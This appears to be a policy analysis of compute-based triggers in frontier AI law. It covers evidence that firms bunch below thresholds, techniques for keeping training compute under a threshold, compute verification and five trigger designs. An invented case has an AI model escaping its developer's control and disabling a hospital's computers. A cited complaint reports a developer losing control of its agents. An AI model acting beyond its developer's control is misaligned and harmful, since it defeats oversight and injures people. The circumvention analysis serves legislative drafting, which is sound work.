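A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how this threshold affected firm size. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so they could estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the law. They found more firms than this estimate just below 50 employees and fewer from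 50 to about 58. Beyond that, growing was worth the cost of the extra duties. Firms just below the threshold were also more likely to stay the same size. Of those with 49 employees, 12% still had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47.

Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

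*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) offers a different explanation for the cluster, which is that companies under-report their headcount on tax returns. The spike at 49 disappeared when Askenazy and colleagues counted workers from payroll records instead. Employers state their own headcount on the tax return, and a wrong figure carries no tax penalty. Payroll records list every worker, and errors there can bring heavy fines.

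The share of firms that declared fewer workers than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms also tended to omit just enough workers to stay below it, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce. The chance that a firm omitted one worker jumped at 50 workers, the chance that it omitted two jumped at 51, and so on.

Garicano and colleagues had noticed that the jump was weaker in payroll data. They replied that their estimate depends mainly on a general shortage of firms above 50 employees, which remains. The cost to the economy is therefore still disputed, but misreporting better explains the spike. Firms that under-reported also grew about as fast as the others.

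The result on compliance is more worrying for anyone drafting a trigger. The law based the duty to have a works council on a firm's actual number of workers, but in practice compliance followed the number the employer declared. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual workforce did.

### Share values and bank assets

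The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US public companies to hire an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls. Regulators exempted companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected the float from annual filings for 1993 to 2015 and counted the filings in each $1 million band. He then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, excluding bands near the threshold, and compared the curve with the actual counts.

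He found no clustering before the act. From 2003 to 2015, there were 151 more filings between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 the curve predicted, an excess of about 13%. Almost all of it came before 2010.

A small cluster of companies just below the threshold could mean that the audit rule cost little to follow or that the float was hard to reduce. Dharmapala doubts that reducing it was very hard, because earlier studies had found companies doing so. Some invested less or paid out more cash. Some released bad news in the quarter when their float was measured, and others changed only their paperwork, classifying more shareholders as insiders, whose shares don't count.

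Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found that banks also cluster just below $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, the two sizes at which the Dodd-Frank Act added duties. They found no such clusters before the act, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where crossing had no legal effect. They estimated that the duties cost a $50 billion bank about $4.2 million a year. The clusters shrank after a 2018 law relaxed the rules.

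Banks mostly delayed crossing the $10 billion threshold rather than avoiding it permanently. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks took in deposits more slowly as they approached the threshold, then crossed it by buying another bank. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The banks they bought were larger and riskier than usual, a side effect that the threshold's drafters presumably did not want.

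If AI developers act the same way, those planning to go slightly over a threshold are the most likely to scale back to stay under it. A developer that would otherwise use 1.1 × 10^26 operations gives up little by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25, but one that wants to use 5 × 10^26 would have to give up most of its training run to avoid publishing a safety framework.

### No documented case in AI

No AI developer is publicly known to have kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid a law. The methods that exposed French firms and American banks wouldn't find one, because there are too few models and outside estimates of their compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An excess of 13% among the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 operations would be about four models.

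Training compute just below a threshold, like that of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, is not evidence that a developer deliberately stayed under it, because some models will land there by chance. Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 operations are not evidence of avoidance either, because compute is expensive and developers would try to use less of it even if there were no law.

Better evidence would be an internal document that gave the threshold as a reason for a design, or a design that cost the developer more than the saved compute was worth. With many more models, researchers could also repeat the test that Alvero and colleagues ran on banks and check whether compute totals bunch below 10^25 but not below a nearby number that no law uses.

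### Dividing the training

Pistillo and Villalobos examined how a developer could reach a given level of capability while less of its training compute counted toward a legal threshold, under the laws and bills that existed at the start of 2025. Because the techniques are all ordinary engineering, Pistillo and Villalobos propose changing what the law counts, so that a regulator doesn't have to prove that a developer meant to avoid the threshold.

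One way to avoid a threshold is to divide training into steps. A developer could train a model to just under the threshold, then continue with general-purpose data and call the second step fine-tuning. Biden's executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the original model was already above the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derived this figure from a published scaling law, in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest improvement they could reliably distinguish from noise was a 2% fall in error, which requires this much compute relative to the original run:

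0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more, which they rounded up. The allowance would spare the developers of more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, nearly all of which used very little compute.

The 15% figure assumes that an operation spent on fine-tuning adds about as much ability as one spent on pretraining. That assumption has become less accurate because reinforcement learning has since added much more ability per operation. Even in early 2025, the authors noted an exception in which 0.1% to 1% of the original compute had greatly improved a model's performance. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting all later training by the developer.

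A related technique, model expansion, adds untrained parameters to a finished model and then trains the larger model. It saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious.

Training can also be divided between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.15 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's guidelines the second company does not take on a provider's duties. The model would be covered only if the Commission designated it. SB 53 would add the two runs together when applying its own threshold.

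Bank law has a tested way to handle companies under common ownership. As Ballew and colleagues point out, a holding company cannot escape the rules at the $10 billion threshold by splitting itself into several smaller banks. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue together, and a drafter could apply the same rule to their training compute.

### Building on another model

A developer can also use an existing model to train a new one. Distillation is the best-known method. In reinforcement learning, a trained system can demonstrate tasks to a new one. In one experiment, the new system matched a conventionally trained one in about a tenth of the steps and then surpassed it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such methods could reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten.

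A particular concern is a developer that trains a large model, never releases it, and sells only a smaller model that learned from it. A regulator that checks only released models would miss the large one.

They suggested that the law either cover any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for models built this way. When they wrote, fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above 10^24 operations, so the lower threshold looked manageable. They warned that the number could grow quickly because these methods are cheap, and a team of six had built one of their examples.

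The first answer is better targeted, but a small company that distills someone else's model usually can't find out the teacher's compute total. A legislature could limit the rule to teachers that the same company or its affiliates trained. This would deal with the unreleased teacher, and the developer would always know the compute total, but the rule would still miss models distilled from a competitor's.

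### Shifting compute to use

The last route is to train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They proposed converting the extra compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the model's training total. A model trained with 10^24 operations but run at 1,000 times the normal compute per request would then count as one trained with 10^26 operations.

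This is the weakest of their proposals. The exchange rate differs by task, and in mathematics and coding the possible saving is so large that regulators would have to watch hundreds of models. Users may also choose how long a model works, so its legal status could depend on what a customer does later. They thought the route might be too expensive to be attractive, because the developer pays again for every request. That expense is a deterrent for a product with a billion users, but it matters much less for a company that runs one model intensively on its own research, or for a criminal with a single valuable target.

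A capability test would deal with this more simply, provided that the statute specifies how much compute the tester must let the model use.

### Who knows the number

The French firms could under-report because nobody compared the tax return with the payroll. AI regulators are in a weaker position because they may have no second record to compare. The developer learns its compute total and test results first, and regulators mostly rely on the developer to report them.

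Outsiders can check compliance with a duty to publish much more easily than with a duty to notify. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. Anyone can notice that a document is missing from a website. But if a company says nothing about a model whose compute total is secret, outsiders have no reason to suspect that it owed a notice.

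Ansari reviewed 20 technical ways of governing computing hardware and rated how ready each was. The most useful today is the cloud provider's billing record. Providers already keep these records to charge customers, so they have their own reasons to keep them accurate. But the records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and nobody adds up one customer's bills from several providers.

A regulator who had the bill could estimate the total from it. Suppose a company ran 30,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed:

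30,000 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

At 30% the same bill implies 7.8 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% it implies 1.3 × 10^26. A regulator could use the bill to show that a company's claim of 10^25 was false, but couldn't tell from it whether the model was above or below 10^26. The regulator would also need to know how much of the time went to experiments and other models.

Other methods can reveal that training is happening without measuring it well. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published error rates for this method. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain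 counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to alter the readings.

An auditor inside the company could do better than any of these. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes and compute allocation, so they can separate the final training run from everything else. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. But current audits still rely partly on the company's honesty.

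For the next few years, regulators can probably catch large lies from companies that rent their computers, but they will have trouble catching small understatements, or lies from companies that own their data centres.

### Who influences the update

The same lack of information affects decisions about where to set the threshold. California's Department of Technology has to consider views from inside and outside the industry, but only the developers know which of their models a new threshold would cover. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets no end date for the yearly recommendations. This also helps well-organized companies, whose lobbyists can plan years ahead.

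Companies also know the most about what compliance costs, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Alvero and colleagues found that banks' own estimates of the cost of Dodd-Frank were usually much larger than their behaviour implied. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a summary by three finance professors of their work on US public companies, reports costs 10% to 70% below those in surveys and earlier studies. Part of that gap arises because their method subtracts any benefit the company gets from the rule. Still, when a company says a threshold must rise because compliance is too expensive, officials should ask for invoices and records of staff hours.

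The threshold a company prefers depends on where it stands relative to the current one. A company slightly above the threshold saves money if the threshold rises. A company far above it will be covered anyway, and may want it lowered so that competitors bear the same costs. A company whose training is becoming more efficient may want the threshold frozen, because its models will drop below it without any change in the law. Companies that have already planned next year's training may also want it frozen, to avoid surprises.

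Either small or large companies may gain overall from a threshold. Garicano and colleagues found that small firms gained the most in France, because they avoided the duties and paid lower wages. In simulations by Alvero and colleagues, the largest banks gained market share despite facing the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small banks entered.

### Testing the claim of capture

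Regulatory capture means that a rule comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. People use the term for two nearly opposite complaints about AI laws: that the leading companies want heavy rules to keep out competitors, and that they want weak rules for themselves.

If the first complaint is right, leading companies will ask for duties that hurt their rivals more than themselves. OpenAI's 2026 request to strengthen SB 53 fits this poorly, because the extra monitoring would fall mainly on OpenAI and a few companies like it, and small developers would stay outside the law. The timing also suggests a simpler motive. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating European and federal arrangements. It changed its position after the Hugging Face break-in, when it badly needed to look responsible.

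Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 is harder to interpret, because it would cover more of the company's own models but probably cost medium-sized competitors more. Anthropic could be sincere and still gain an advantage.

The second complaint has more support, since California's legislators weakened SB 53 in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns. One change raised the revenue threshold, which exempts smaller rivals. A company that wanted to use the law to keep those rivals out would seek the opposite.

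Companies can also gain by influencing the form of a law while accepting tougher duties. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* that OpenAI now supports "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that could become a national standard. That would spare the company a patchwork of state laws. It would also make the wording of early state laws more important, and OpenAI is offering some of that wording.

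A company's request for stricter rules is weak evidence about its motives. An agency can judge the request better by working out which companies would bear the cost, but it needs the compute totals for their models. A legislature could require every frontier developer to file those totals confidentially before each review. That would probably limit the companies' influence more than inviting more people to comment, because academics and smaller firms now comment without knowing which models are near the threshold.

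## One model under five designs: when duties begin and who decides

The same model can come under a frontier AI law in February, in May or not at all, depending on how the legislature wrote the trigger. The following case is invented. In 2027, a company that had $2 billion in revenue the year before takes these steps:

- in February, it trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, its only large model;
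- in April, its staff start using the model inside the company;
- in May, its testers find that the model can break into well-defended computer networks;
- in July, it releases the model;
- in August, it loses control of the model, which disables a hospital's computers, and patients are hurt.

Three of the five designs below are American-style laws with a compute threshold. To keep the comparison fair, all three use SB 53's two tiers of duties. Every developer above the threshold must file basic reports on models and incidents, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must also have a safety framework.

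### A threshold only the legislature can change

Under a law like SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the company has no duties in 2027 because its model is at 60% of the threshold. The discovery in May and the injuries in August don't change that.

Suppose an agency had recommended a threshold of 5 × 10^25 on 1 January 2027, and legislators agreed that autumn. The change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than four months after the incident. Even then, the duty to publish a report might never apply to the model. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A model released in July 2027 would need a report in 2028 only if the company changed it substantially, and large developers write their own account of how they judge whether a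 change is substantial.

Legislators and the governor set the date when duties begin. Opponents can delay it by stalling the bill. Anyone can lobby, but the company has nothing to appeal because nobody has made a decision about its particular model.

The state could still sue after August. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, which don't depend on training compute. A lawsuit like this may make other companies more careful, but it comes too late to require a safety plan in February.

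### A presumption with exceptions

The model's training compute is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate its total training compute before it starts the main training run. If this company settles its plans on 20 January, it must notify the Commission by 3 February.

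The start date of the heavier duties is less clear. The Commission expects the provider to assess risks throughout the model's life, which it counts from the start of the main training run. But the Act's preamble ties providers' duties to placing a model on the EU market, and this company doesn't release its model until July. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. So if staff use the model to run a paid service from April, the duties apply by April. If they use it only for research, the company could argue that the duties don't apply until July.

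Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats the matter as an open question. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the preamble treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that wants useful work from a model will usually do this, because the model needs tools and permissions. The period at issue could be long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites METR's estimate that companies' best internal models are about two months ahead of their public ones.

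The company could ask for an exemption when it sends its notice, supporting the request with forecasts of the model's test results. Its chances are poor, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. Promising good safeguards wouldn't help, because the Commission doesn't accept them as grounds for an exemption.

Suppose the Commission granted the exception anyway in April. The company would be free of the heavier duties from the day it learned of the decision. If the discovery in May substantially changed the facts behind that decision, the company would have to notify the Commission again, and the Commission could reverse the decision. Before refusing an exception, the Commission must show the company a draft decision and consider its reply. The company can challenge a refusal in court, but its duties continue in the meantime.

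Outsiders have a smaller role. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a public list of models with systemic risk, so a rival or a journalist could notice if a model was missing.

### A yearly agency rule

Suppose an agency must set the threshold by 1 January each year, as SB 1047 would have required. If the agency chose 5 × 10^25 for 2027, the company would need a safety framework as soon as it started training in February. If the agency chose 7 × 10^25, the company would have no duties that year.

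A law could impose duties even earlier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training began, to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. But the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A run of this size would have cost about $60 million at 2023 prices, so the model would probably have been exempt whatever threshold the agency set. The example leaves out the cost condition.

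The agency head sets the date, together with anyone who must approve the rule. SB 1047 gave that power to a nine-member board, with one seat for the AI industry, one for the open-source community and others for experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

A slow agency could delay the duties, because SB 1047 kept the old threshold in force until the agency adopted a new one. If the agency adopted a threshold of 5 × 10^25 only in June, the rule would come too late for the training run but possibly in time for the release. Companies and others could comment on the draft rule, and the company could sue over the final one.

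SB 1047 had another weakness. It required the agency to consider how much compute developers had used to train *covered* models that were likely to enable serious harm. A dangerous model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations was not a covered model, so the agency would have had to learn about it from another source.

### A formula

A legislature could also set the threshold at one tenth of the largest known training run on 1 January. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If nobody disclosed a larger one before 2027, the threshold would be:

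0.1 × (5 × 10^26) = 5 × 10^25

The model exceeds this by 20%, so the company's duties begin in February even though no official chose the number. Such a formula would also keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

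But 20% is a small margin when outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. If Grok 4 really took 6.5 × 10^26 operations, the correct threshold would be 6.5 × 10^25 and the company would have no duties. The same would happen if a rival disclosed a run of 10^27 operations in December. The date therefore depends on whoever estimates the largest run and on what other companies choose to disclose. The company can dispute the estimate, but it doesn't have its rivals' records.

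A formula meant to cover a fixed level of ability would work differently. Suppose the threshold started at 10^26 on 1 January 2026 and fell threefold a year. By 1 February 2027 it would be:

10^26 ÷ 3^(13/12) ≈ 3 × 10^25

The model is over this threshold too. For this company, whether the threshold falls or rises matters much more than the exact rate. Any rate of decline above about 1.6-fold a year would cover the model by February, and the Epoch AI newsletter post on training efficiency gives a personal 80% interval that starts at twofold. If the threshold instead rose from 10^26 at the fivefold yearly growth of the largest runs, it would be about 5.7 × 10^26, and the model would be far below it.

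A drafter would still have to name a source for the rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, but it bases this on the falling price of running models, not on the compute needed to train them.

### The company's own tests

Under the last design, duties begin when the developer's own tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. Here that happens in May, three months after training and a month after staff began using the model. Until then, the law does not protect the model against theft.

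The manager who signs off on the test results sets the date when duties begin. SB 53 already gives large developers similar discretion, since they define the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks that could indicate a catastrophic risk.

This date is the easiest for the company to delay. It could schedule the tests for September, or call the May result inconclusive and order another round. The duties might then begin only after the hospital attack. A company may also be slow to notice an incident. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it days later.

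Hardly anyone could contest the company's finding, because outsiders wouldn't know about it unless an auditor or an employee reported it. A legislature could remove much of the company's discretion by requiring a test before internal use begins, in which case the company would have had to look for the capability by April.

| Design | Earliest duties | Who fixes the date | What could delay it | Who can contest it |
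|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26, changed only by the legislature | January 2028, if legislators lower the threshold in 2027 | Legislators and the governor | A stalled bill or a veto | Anyone can lobby; the company has no decision to appeal |
| 10^25 presumption | Notice by early February; heavier duties between February and July | The company, by estimating compute; the Commission, by granting exceptions | A missed notice or a dispute over internal use | The company, before the Commission and in court |
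| Yearly agency rule | February, if the agency chose 5 × 10^25 | The agency head and any approving board | A late rule or a lawsuit | Anyone can comment; the company can sue |
| One tenth of the largest run | February | Whoever estimates the largest run | A higher estimate or a rival's disclosure | The company, without its rivals' records |
| The company's own tests | May | The company's testers and managers | Late or repeated tests | Almost nobody outside the company |

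### A startup with the same model

Suppose the developer is instead a startup with $20 million in revenue. It could plausibly pay for the training run. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If training costs have fallen accordingly, three years of such growth would cut the cost of the run from $60 million to about $18 million, which investors could cover.

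Two results change for the startup. Under the agency rule and the formula, the large company needed a safety framework in February, but the startup falls below the $500 million revenue threshold and doesn't need one. Its first compulsory document is the basic report it publishes at release in July, five months later. The startup also doesn't have to send the state the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers normally send every three months, so the state could easily hear nothing about the May discovery. The startup would still have to report the August incident within 15 days.

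The other three dates stay the same. The EU's presumption has no revenue test, so the startup must also send a notice by early February. The capability trigger still applies in May, although a startup with fewer testers might take longer to find the danger. Under the legislature's threshold, neither company has duties in 2027. If legislators lowered the threshold for 2028, the startup would have only the basic duties.

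### Postponing, deciding in advance and delegating

All five laws leave something open when the legislature passes them, but in different ways. A legislature postpones a decision if it must vote again before anyone's duties change. It decides in advance if it settles what will happen if certain facts hold, so that somebody only has to measure them. It delegates if it leaves a judgement to somebody else.

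One way to tell these apart is to imagine different people in the same jobs. If another agency head could look at the same facts and choose a different date, the legislature has delegated the decision. It has decided in advance if any competent person would arrive at the same date, and it has postponed the decision if no official can set a date at all.

The law modelled on SB 53 specifies in advance that a model at 6 × 10^25 triggers no duties for now, and postpones the question of whether that should continue. The agency gives advice each year, but this isn't delegation because the advice changes nobody's duties. California's legislators moved from delegating to postponing when they struck out the Attorney General's rulemaking power. In the example, only six months pass between training and the incident, so a change that takes a year from recommendation to effect would come too late for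 this model, though it may help with the company's next one.

The EU decided in advance that the February notice is required and left exceptions to the Commission. Nobody has clearly decided whether internal use counts, so in April the company will have to decide for itself, by complying or not. The Commission can disagree, but its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law definitively. Unclear wording can therefore let the regulated company make the first decision on a question that legislators never meant to delegate.

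The yearly rule delegates the threshold to an agency, but the legislature still decides in advance what happens if the agency does nothing. If the old threshold of 10^26 operations stays in force, the law does not cover this company while the agency delays. With a statutory default of 10^25, the company would be covered during the delay and would have reason to want the agency to act quickly. SB 1047 combined both methods in one definition, in which the agency would have chosen the number of operations and the dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index.

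With the formula, the legislature sets the rule in advance but leaves the measurement to people it may not have chosen, including rival companies that decide what to disclose. The capability trigger delegates much more, because the legislature sets the consequence of a dangerous result but the regulated company decides whether there is one. This gives the company more control over when its duties begin than any of the other four designs does, although the law can look strict because it names the danger directly.

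A legislature can also use different methods for different duties, as a two-stage trigger does. It could decide in advance who must, starting in February, protect a model against theft, and let an official decide whether the model can be released. The official would have about two months to judge the May test results, if the company is required to hand them over.
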